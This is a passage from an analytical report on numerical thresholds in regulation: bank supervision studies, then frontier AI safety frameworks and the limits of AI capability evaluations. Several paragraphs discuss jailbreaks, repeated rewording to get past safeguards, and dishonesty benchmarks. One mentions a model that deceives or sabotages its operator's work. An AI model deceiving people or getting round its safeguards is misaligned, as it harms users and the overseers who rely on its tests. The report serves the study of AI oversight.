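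Federally chartered savings and loans faced the same capital requirements and investment limits everywhere, so the move changed supervision and left the rules alone. Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, estimated its effect as

(change in the affected district) − (change in the other districts).

The subtraction removes the effect of nationwide changes on savings and loans. As a share of assets, risky property lending rose 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the affected district than elsewhere, and the difference exceeded 7 points by the end of 1985. Savings and loans there also grew 15 to 21 per cent faster. Congress had recently given these institutions wider powers to make such loans, so the missing supervisors had been restraining lending that the law allowed.

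Reported capital rose by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of assets relative to other districts, which made the district look safer. But the institutions achieved this increase by counting items such as goodwill and deferred losses. Without those items, capital fell by about 1 percentage point.

The extra risk-taking stopped in 1986, when the other districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for a six-week inspection campaign that led to a surge of enforcement actions. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the gap in supervision caused about 24 additional failures at a cost of $5.4 billion. Failed institutions in the district also had roughly three times the odds of being below the 3 per cent capital requirement a year before they closed, but the district had too few supervisors and examiners to act on these breaches.

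Two comparisons suggest that the falling price of oil, on which Texas and Louisiana depended, does not explain the effect. Arkansas produced little oil but showed the same effect when compared with neighbouring Missouri. Similar commercial banks in the district, which answered to other supervisors, did not increase their risky lending. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), reports the same pattern of riskier loans, faster growth and costlier failures.

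The study can't show which part of supervision mattered. Supervisors in the 1980s relied heavily on visits, requests to boards and negotiated agreements, and only officials in Washington could issue a cease-and-desist order. Savings and loans may have held back because they feared an order, or just because someone was watching. The result refutes the strong claim only if a fix made under that kind of pressure counts as compelled, but it does rule out the idea that supervisors achieve nothing beyond enforcing numerical limits. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* likewise found, for more recent years, that banks which received more supervisory attention held safer loans without growing more slowly or earning less.

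### How fast supervisors close failing banks

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) comes closest to measuring the speed of correction. It uses confidential records of US commercial bank examinations from 2000 to 2023. More than 80 per cent of the banks that failed had first faced a public enforcement action, compared with 35 per cent of those that survived. Only about 25 per cent of the failed banks had faced prompt corrective action, the system tied to capital ratios, so supervisors evidently used their other powers much more often.

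This comparison doesn't show that the open standard works better, because all of these banks failed anyway, and supervisors may have used their other powers earlier because the ratios had not yet fallen. The 25 per cent figure may also understate the effect of the ratios, because some restrictions apply automatically when a bank's capital category drops, without a separate enforcement action.

Correia and colleagues used the same rotation of federal and state examiners to test whether strictness speeds up bank closures. Some banks happened to get the stricter federal examiners early in the 2008 financial crisis and remained under closer scrutiny afterwards. These banks were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail during the crisis, which roughly doubled the usual risk, and the failing ones closed about a year sooner and cost the insurance fund less. But their lending fell even in categories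 where few borrowers defaulted, so a stricter examiner is not always better.

The capital rules were the same for both groups, and a year is a long delay for a failing bank. Part of the explanation is that examiners influence the ratio itself. A strict examiner makes the bank recognise its losses, which lowers the ratio and gives the regulator grounds to act. Banks often revised their accounts after an examination, and these revisions explain up to half of the fall in a failing bank's capital over its last five years. In a revised abstract, Correia and colleagues conclude that closure decisions rest on hard information about capital, which supervision partly produces.

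### Why the effect of a number is hard to isolate

None of these studies compares similar firms under a numerical requirement and an open-ended one. The fuel and trial studies examine how firms respond to a numerical threshold. The banking studies of discretion examine what changes when different people, or more or fewer people, enforce the same rules.

A simple comparison of fix rates for problems with and without a numerical requirement would be misleading, because rule-makers prefer to set numbers where measurement is already easy. Suppose an agency finds 200 problems, half of them easy to measure. It gets 80 per cent of the easy ones fixed and 40 per cent of the hard ones, and a numerical requirement makes no difference to either rate. If numerical requirements apply to 80 of the easy problems and only 20 of the hard ones, the fix rate will be 72 per cent for problems with a requirement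 and 48 per cent for those without.

| | Easy to measure | Hard to measure | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the requirement | 64 of 80 fixed | 8 of 20 fixed | 72% |
| No number | 16 of 20 fixed | 32 of 80 fixed | 48% |

Selection bias can make an agency appear far more effective when it has a numerical threshold, even if the threshold has no effect. It can also make thresholds look less effective than they are, for instance if legislators set them mainly for industries that have resisted every other kind of pressure. Comparing whole sectors makes the problem worse. Car emissions and bank management differ in how precisely anyone can measure them, but also in the size of the penalties, the agency's staff and whether the firm needs permission to sell.

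Researchers could adjust for ease of measurement if they had a good measure of it, but they would also need to know about problems the agency never found. Without a numerical threshold, an agency may not record a weakness as a problem at all, which would make its fix rate look better than it is.

A sudden change in the law would help isolate the effect of a numerical threshold if it replaced a verbal standard with a numerical one for some firms and not for others. The 1994 change to US banking law doesn't allow this comparison, because Congress loosened the regulators' duty to act when it withdrew the ratios. Even a change without this problem might follow a scandal that would have made firms and regulators more careful anyway.

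### Comparison with the three sector records

The statistical and case evidence agree most closely on vehicles, which performed much better on tests their manufacturers knew in advance than on the road. The fuel study also found that this gap widened at every large brand, which the Volkswagen case could not have shown. Volkswagen had broken a specific ban on defeat devices, but a manufacturer that taped over a door seam had not clearly broken any rule. A regulator may therefore be unable to prove a violation even when the gap is widespread.

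Adda and colleagues found little sign of manipulation at the significance level in drug trial results, yet the FDA has approved some drugs partly on favourable analyses that companies devised after seeing the data. These findings probably differ because they concern different stages of the process. The registry contains the results for each trial's declared endpoints. A company argues for overlooking a bad result later, when it applies for approval, and the FDA can be quite flexible in how it uses the results.

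The banking evidence conflicts more seriously. Silicon Valley Bank failed before its supervisors had finished even an informal enforcement action, whereas most failing banks in Correia and colleagues' data had already faced a public one. In those data, the usual cause of trouble was bad loans, and sudden deposit withdrawals very rarely came before a closure. Silicon Valley Bank is therefore a poor guide to how supervisors ordinarily treat a failing bank, though its size and cost make it an important exception. Because official inquiries study disasters, relying on them makes supervisors look slower than they usually are. Statistics on hundreds of small banks, however, may miss the rare large failure that does most of the damage.

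Both the bank studies and the cases show that reported capital can be misleading. At IndyMac and at the savings and loans supervised from Dallas, someone had to challenge the reported figures before a capital threshold could force a correction.

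## What AI safety frameworks specify, clause by clause

In banking and vehicle emissions, officials set the threshold, and firms gain mostly by influencing the measurement. Under a frontier safety framework, the developer chooses the threshold, tests its own model and decides what to do about the result. Laws in California and the European Union now refer to these frameworks, so their exact wording matters for enforcement.

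### From if-then commitments to the Seoul pledges

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic published the first such policy that September. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, set out the reasoning for a wider audience in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on what a developer should do if a model turns out to have a particular ability, such as guiding a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction.

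In a second essay, Karnofsky (2024) reduced the commitment to a formula: if a model has capability X, "risk mitigations Y must be in place", and the developer delays deployment if necessary. X triggers the developer's duty, and Y determines whether the developer has met it, so outsiders can check compliance against a number only if the framework sets a pass mark for Y.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to name thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The pledge was voluntary, and each company could choose its own thresholds. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) quotes two other clauses that leave room for judgement. Companies were to assess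 risks "as appropriate, before and during training", and could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information.

More companies signed later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the non-profit SaferAI, found that twelve companies had published frameworks and six signatories had not. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also found that twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, and that most AI risk management was still voluntary.

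### Six frameworks compared

In METR's comparison of the same twelve companies, the frameworks share many elements, such as capability thresholds, security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and conditions for halting development. They differ more in how precisely they define these elements. The table takes one important clause from each of six frameworks. Anthropic's row comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and the others draw mainly on the texts that Stelling and colleagues quote.

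| Framework | Trigger or test | How the company measures it | Number | Required response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI sharply accelerates AI research | Its own estimate of observed or expected progress | Double the earlier rate | A risk report, with outside review in some cases | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Critical" level of AI self-improvement | Time taken to produce a new generation of model | One-fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months | "Halt further development" | Company leadership, which a board committee may overrule |
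| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI research "substantially accelerating" | Its own evaluations | None | Stronger security and a written safety case | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Meta, 2025 | Model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Threat modelling and tests | None | Stop development if safeguards fail | A leadership team |
| xAI, August 2025 | Release of a model | Share of forbidden requests answered, and a test of dishonesty | Below 1 in 20, and below 1 in 2 | Both are conditions of release | The company, by a loosely described process |
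| Naver, 2024 | Time or improved performance since the last evaluation | Calendar and performance | Three months, or a sixfold improvement | A new evaluation | The board or its risk committee |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Naver use their numbers as triggers, and only xAI uses its numbers to determine whether a model is safe enough to release. In all six frameworks, the company's own people make the decision. Stelling and colleagues quote OpenAI's text as giving its leadership responsibility for "accepting residual risks". Drug companies also propose the endpoints for their own trials, but they cannot approve their own drugs.

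Some frameworks also define severe harm numerically. Under OpenAI's, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs into hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's set the level at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. A risk threshold also needs a probability, and neither company states what probability of such an event it would accept. OpenAI's definition, for example, does not distinguish a one-in-ten chance of thousands of deaths from a one-in-a-million chance.

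### Whether xAI's and Magic's numbers track the danger

In its August 2025 framework, xAI (2025) promised "quantitative thresholds". A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, meaning requests its safeguards should refuse. Its dishonesty rate also had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise appears to believe.

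The limit on answers is relevant to misuse, but because it is an average, it can hide the worst cases. Suppose a test contains 1,000 restricted queries, 40 of them about nerve agents. A model that answered all 40 and refused everything else would pass with an answer rate of 4 per cent. A user can also keep rewording a request. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, 20 attempts give a 64 per cent chance of at least one answer.

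The dishonesty limit is even less informative. A model could lie in 49 of 100 test cases and still qualify for release. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, the danger that a capable system pursues harmful goals of its own. That is a little harsh, since a company would want to know if its model readily deceives people. But a model that scored well on MASK might still sabotage its operator's work, which the benchmark does not test for.

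xAI soon released a model that missed its own limit. Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, did badly on MASK, and xAI explained that the result did not raise serious concerns because few people would use the model as a general assistant. The LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out that the framework made no exception for a model's intended use. The number made the failure easy for an outsider to notice, as a pass mark should. It did not lead to a fix, because xAI was both the firm and the judge.

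Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, promised in its 2024 policy a full set of dangerous-capability tests and safeguards once a model scored above 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. The score is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but it measures programming ability, and a model could in principle give dangerous help with biology while programming poorly. The threshold also became outdated quickly, since leading models were well above it by 2025. It was still better than having no fixed signal to start testing.

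### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. The table gives the overall scores and those for risk analysis, the area that includes thresholds.

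| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 17% |

A company that copied the best clause any competitor had written for each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Most companies could therefore improve considerably by using clauses that already exist. In risk analysis, the same approach would score only 39 per cent, which suggests that there is less good practice to copy on thresholds.

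All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent for defining their risk tolerance, the most risk they will accept. Meta scored highest with 22 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13. No framework expressed tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and none described a process for setting it. Eight companies scored 10 per cent or less on quantitative capability thresholds, often because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful".

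Scores were lower still for numerical standards that safeguards must meet (the Y in Karnofsky's formula), with no company above 10 per cent. Stelling and colleagues write that none specifies a measurable threshold of this kind, such as a success rate below 1 per cent for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). This seems to conflict with xAI's limit of 1 answer in 20, unless they counted that limit as a measure of risk rather than of safeguards. By contrast, ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent for describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model.

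Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and deliberately marked down phrases such as "we may consider", so the low scores and their finding that the frameworks are vague partly reflect what they chose to penalise. They also warn that they scored documents, not conduct, so a careful company would score badly if its framework were brief, and a careless one could score well by promising a great deal. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. A framework also gains points for having a threshold, even one set far too high to catch anything dangerous.

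The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Other rankings differ considerably. AI Lab Watch, which assesses more than frameworks, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent. The study scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since rewritten.

### Anthropic's doubling threshold in use

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the best example so far of a number in a framework being used. Under version 3.4, a model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, so that two years of progress happen in one, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. If more computing power and better algorithms normally multiply a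 developer's effective computing power by 9 each year, a doubled rate would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

Anthropic has had to clarify the wording repeatedly. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant the pace of progress, not the productivity of researchers, which could double without doubling progress. In July it addressed the case where AI tools only offset a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to a factor of 3 a year without AI tools, and the tools kept it at 9, they would have doubled the rate, since two years at a factor of 3 multiply to 9. But the overall trend would not have accelerated, so the threshold would not be met. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy's change log that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

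Outsiders have also found it hard to check whether the threshold has been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The evidence came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

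On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing as basing this on "what we expect from future models" and on the overall rate of progress. The company's report on its newest model, dated the day before, had concluded with some uncertainty that the model itself did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed, whereas expecting a bank to fall below its capital minimum does not put the bank in breach.

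Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It requires outside review of a risk report if the public version leaves out important information, and it triggers some conditional promises about competitors. But Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described the company's latest steps as voluntary and unilateral, and proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI self-improvement. A developer can hold back a product without a clause that requires it, but it can then also resume whenever it chooses.

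OpenAI has had a similar experience with a threshold defined in words. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached its Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI commendably published this the day after reaching that conclusion. But outsiders had no measured value to compare with a limit, and had to rely on OpenAI's tests and its experts' opinions.

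### How companies have revised their promises

Developers can rewrite their frameworks whenever they like, and several have removed numbers or firm wording. The table gives some of the clearest cases.

| Framework | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Evaluate models every three months | Every six months |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release no model above "medium risk" | May release a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards |
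| xAI, August 2025 | Notify law enforcement "immediately" | "We may notify" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI research accelerating, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | Accelerating "from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The safety case "will be updated" | "May be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause if required safeguards are not ready | Pause only in certain competitive situations |

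In 2024, Anthropic extended its limit for completing evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work. It disclosed that it had finished an earlier round three days late and said the extra time had improved the evaluations. The reason for the change is sensible, and Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure. The numerical limit made the breach clear, but the policy was voluntary, so Anthropic alone decided how to respond.

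The same revision dropped a requirement to test with a sixfold safety buffer, which was meant to keep a model from reaching a dangerous level between evaluations. Anthropic reported that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. Dropping the requirement is more honest than pretending to comply with it, but the uncertainty that made a buffer desirable remains.

xAI missed a larger deadline. In a draft of February 2025, xAI (2025) planned to publish an updated version within three months, but the August framework took six. According to Stelling and colleagues, the draft contained specific capability thresholds that the final version left out, and Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests. The draft applied only to future models, so this was not a clear breach. xAI's newer framework, which xAI (2026) published in June, groups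 the behaviours it tests into potential for abuse, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and skills with both harmless and harmful uses.

Other revisions tightened the text. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind was covering more kinds of risk, even as it made some definitions less precise. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new version clearly better organised and welcomed its attention to misaligned models that OpenAI uses internally. Since February 2026 Anthropic has promised a risk report every three to six months, and in April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the board, the right to demand an outside review. These additions mostly require the company to explain itself, without setting the level of risk it should accept.

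Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy is the most important of these changes. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks "below acceptable levels". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if those safeguards were not ready in time. Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons when it announced the new version, and Stelling and colleagues contrast this openness with the largely unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

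Anthropic argues that the danger depends on the whole industry, because if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company therefore separated what it will do alone from what it thinks everyone should do. It also found that listing required controls for future models was "overly rigid", because better tests and safeguards kept appearing. Microsoft likewise expects to revise its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) significantly as the science develops.

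The argument about rigidity is the one Kaplow makes for open standards when a hazard is new. But it only justifies leaving the tests open, because Anthropic could keep changing its tests and still let someone else judge the results. Anthropic accepts this when it writes that third parties would ideally decide which safety arguments are adequate.

Some companies now also keep a separate document for their legal duties. In May, OpenAI (2026) introduced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers matters such as safety mitigations, incident reporting and responsibility for managing risk. OpenAI explained that its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Separating the two may clarify what the law requires, but it could also leave a company's most ambitious promises in the document that is harder to enforce.

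### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Several frameworks measure risk relative to other companies' models. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that matched a dangerous product already on the market might not cross it. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk its model adds to the risk from competitors' models. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's conditions include publicly acknowledging the change and keeping its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

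Even under Anthropic's older policy, the company "might decide to lower" its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones. In version 3.4, Anthropic instead promises to delay development or deployment as needed in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, and its own protections are worse. Neither promise applies if several companies are close in capability and at least one is careless. That is probably the most likely situation in a fast race, although the policy adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

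Relative standards can be reasonable. In Kasa and Spiegel's model of bank closures, comparing a bank with its industry filters out the effects of recessions that no bank could have prevented. Unlike a recession, however, a competitor's weak safeguards are a company's choice. Suppose two developers take turns releasing models, each accepting 10 per cent more risk than the other's latest model. After ten turns, the risk is about 2.6 times its starting level, although neither company went far beyond its rival. Stelling and colleagues report that some researchers fear a collective decline of this kind. They also cite the Frontier Model Forum's opposing concern that a fixed threshold could penalise careful companies if their competitors ignore it.

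A regulator with authority over every developer could solve this problem by holding them all to the same standard. A regulator that can only enforce each company's own framework would have serious difficulty enforcing a relative clause, because to prove a breach it would also have to show how dangerous the competitors' models were.

### Rewriting one clause

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model with High capability. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as strengthening this requirement, and the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) itself suggests kinds of evidence that could support a decision. But AI Lab Watch objected that the framework's sections on safeguards generally do not specify a level of assurance. A regulator that tried to enforce the phrase would face the *LabMD*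 problem of equally qualified experts who disagree. Ambiguity elsewhere in the framework has already led to a dispute over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

An enforceable version for biological and chemical weapons might read as follows. The values are invented.

> Before OpenAI offers the public a model with High biological and chemical capability, a laboratory chosen by the regulator will test the model with 2,000 prohibited requests, drawn at random from a collection that OpenAI has not seen. The laboratory will use the jailbreak methods listed in the annex. The model passes if it gives a usable answer to at most 12 requests. The laboratory will repeat the test every six months. If a released model fails, OpenAI must obtain a pass within 14 days or withdraw public access, and must pay a fixed penalty for each day it is late. Only the regulator may extend the deadline, and it must publish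 its reasons.

This version supplies a metric (usable answers), a test, a value, a deadline and a consequence. It also takes the power to grant a waiver away from the company. The limit of 12 works like the FDA's requirement for the lower end of a vaccine's confidence interval. If the model's true rate of usable answers were 1 per cent, it would give 12 or fewer in only about 4 per cent of such tests, so a pass is fairly strong evidence that the rate is lower. xAI's limit of 1 in 20 would have allowed 99 usable answers in the same test.

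The rewritten clause still requires somebody to judge whether an answer is "usable". Its annex will go out of date as people invent new jailbreaks. A company whose system gives 12 usable answers passes even if all 12 concern the same deadly agent, though a second limit for the most dangerous topics would help. The clause also assumes that a laboratory can measure the rate reliably, which is uncertain for AI systems.

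Companies can write a clause with most of these elements. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) set a goal of having an internal method by 1 January 2027 that would find jailbreaks as well as or better than all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic reported that it had met the goal in October 2026. The goal had a metric, a comparison and a date, but Anthropic judged the result itself and would have faced no penalty for missing it. The company describes its roadmap targets as public goals rather than hard commitments.

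An inspector could check some clauses without a performance threshold. G42 promises an external audit every year, and it would be easy to establish whether one took place. Anthropic promises not to impose contracts that would discourage employees from raising safety concerns in public, and a single such contract would prove a breach. The enforceable parts of these frameworks are mostly about procedure, as Coglianese and Lazer's work on management-based rules would suggest. Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance roughly once a year, but limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer can therefore report that a risk report came out late, but has no mandate to find that the risk was too high.

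## Whether AI capabilities and safeguards can be measured well enough for a pass mark

The rewritten OpenAI clause depended on a laboratory being able to count a model's usable answers reliably. To support a pass mark, a test must measure what the rule is meant to control, give similar results when another laboratory repeats it, have a known margin of error, and be hard to pass without making the product safer. Blood-alcohol tests do well on all four criteria, while tests of AI models do well on some, mostly when they measure a narrow property.

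### Measuring the right thing

Developers cannot safely test for the worst harms directly, so they use proxies. The Frontier Model Forum describes one for biological weapons, in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps, some with access to a model and some without. Researchers then compare the two groups' success rates. The result is useful only to the extent that the simulated steps resemble the real ones.

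A trial of this kind is expensive, so it is likely to be small. Suppose 12 of 30 novices succeed with the model and 6 of 30 succeed without it. The model appears to double the success rate, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.9 to 4.6. The data are compatible with both no help and a fourfold improvement. If a rule allowed at most a doubling, the developer and the regulator could cite the same trial for opposite conclusions about whether the model complied.

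A rule also has to specify whether the laboratory tests the model or the product. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users. A capability test on Mythos shows how much harm could follow if Fable's safeguards failed, but it doesn't measure how often they fail.

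The tasks that are easiest to score may also misrepresent what a model can do. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Those tasks are also the easiest to test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. A limit on automated research that relied on coding scores could therefore take effect well before models could direct research.

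### How many tests a limit needs

If a system fails each independent test with probability p, it has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through n tests without a failure. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p, a regulator needs enough tests to bring that chance down to 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For a limit of 1 per cent, n is 299. This calculation is the exact version of the 3/n rule for rare catastrophes. The table also shows how many tests the regulator needs if it allows one failure.

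| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

Running 30,000 short prompts costs little, but running 30,000 realistic tasks is much harder because each lasts several hours and needs an expert to judge the result.

A small test will also often fail systems that meet the standard. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 tests without a failure. It would need a true rate of about 1 in 2,800 to have a 90 per cent chance of passing. A developer would reasonably ask for a larger test that allows a few failures, such as the one in the rewritten clause, which allows 12 in 2,000 requests.

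### Why AI tests are rarely independent

All these figures assume that test results are independent of each other, which is doubtful for AI systems because a model that handles a prompt correctly once will probably do so again. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined repeated attempts by 26 AI systems at 228 software tasks. If the attempts had been independent, about 60 per cent of the sets of repeats should have been all successes or all failures, but 83 per cent were.

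Statisticians can adjust for this with an effective sample size. If a laboratory runs each prompt m times, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt, then n tests are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose the laboratory runs 13 prompts 23 times each and sees no failures in the 299 tests. With a correlation of 0.5, it has the equivalent of about 25 independent tests and can rule out only failure rates above about 11 per cent. If runs of the same prompt always agree, it has 13, and the figure is about 21 per cent.

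Using more prompts helps, but prompts written by one team may all miss the same weakness. People who misuse a model also search for a prompt that works rather than choosing prompts at random, and they can share what they find. Since every copy of the model has the same weakness, a shared prompt may work everywhere. The time skilled testers need to defeat a safeguard may be a better measure of how well it resists deliberate attack. Some safes are rated this way, by how many minutes an expert with tools takes to break in.

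### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. It is the length of task that METR predicts a model will complete successfully half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

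Models had outgrown METR's old tasks, so in January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a human at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Three weeks later it added Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the 95 per cent confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and called the test nearly saturated. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

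If time horizons keep growing about tenfold a year, a model with a 27-hour horizon would be followed a year later by one with a horizon of about 270 hours. Timing four people on each of 31 tasks of that length would take over 33,000 hours, or nearly 17 years of full-time work. A legislature that wrote a particular set of tasks into law would have to replace those tasks almost continually.

The estimates also depend on choices that reasonable analysts make differently. METR (2026) explored some of these in March, with the results below.

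| Change to the analysis | Effect on the estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | Opus 4.6 falls from about 12 hours to 7.2 |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 9 |
| Fit a different reasonable curve | Recent models fall by up to 35% |
| Cap task lengths at 8 hours | Recent models fall by 10–15% |

If a law had set a limit of ten hours, Opus 4.6 would have been over it when measured on all the tasks, but under it when measured on only the private ones. The second row shows a stranger effect, in which improving a model's record on easy tasks lowers its score. This happens because METR fits a curve to the model's successes at every task length. A few failures on trivial tasks flatten the curve, which moves the point where the model succeeds half the time out to longer tasks. This matters little for following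 a trend, but a company's lawyers would use it to challenge a finding that a model had crossed a legal limit.

A horizon at 50 per cent reliability is also a poor guide to safety, where the interest is in rare failures. METR's formula for the horizon at a success rate p is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β),

where h is the 50 per cent horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, a model has an 80 per cent horizon of about 1.2 hours and a 99 per cent horizon of about 20 seconds. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

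Human completion times are another source of error. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had no valid human timing for 29 per cent of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. They also found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so a rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 represents much less progress than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The trend is more robust than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that systematic errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 is a little over four months of progress. An error of that size would be tolerable in a trigger that only requires more testing or a report, since the duty would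 start a few months early or late. It is much harder to accept in a pass mark, because the developer would contest an order to withdraw a particular model.

### How companies have decided whether a threshold was crossed

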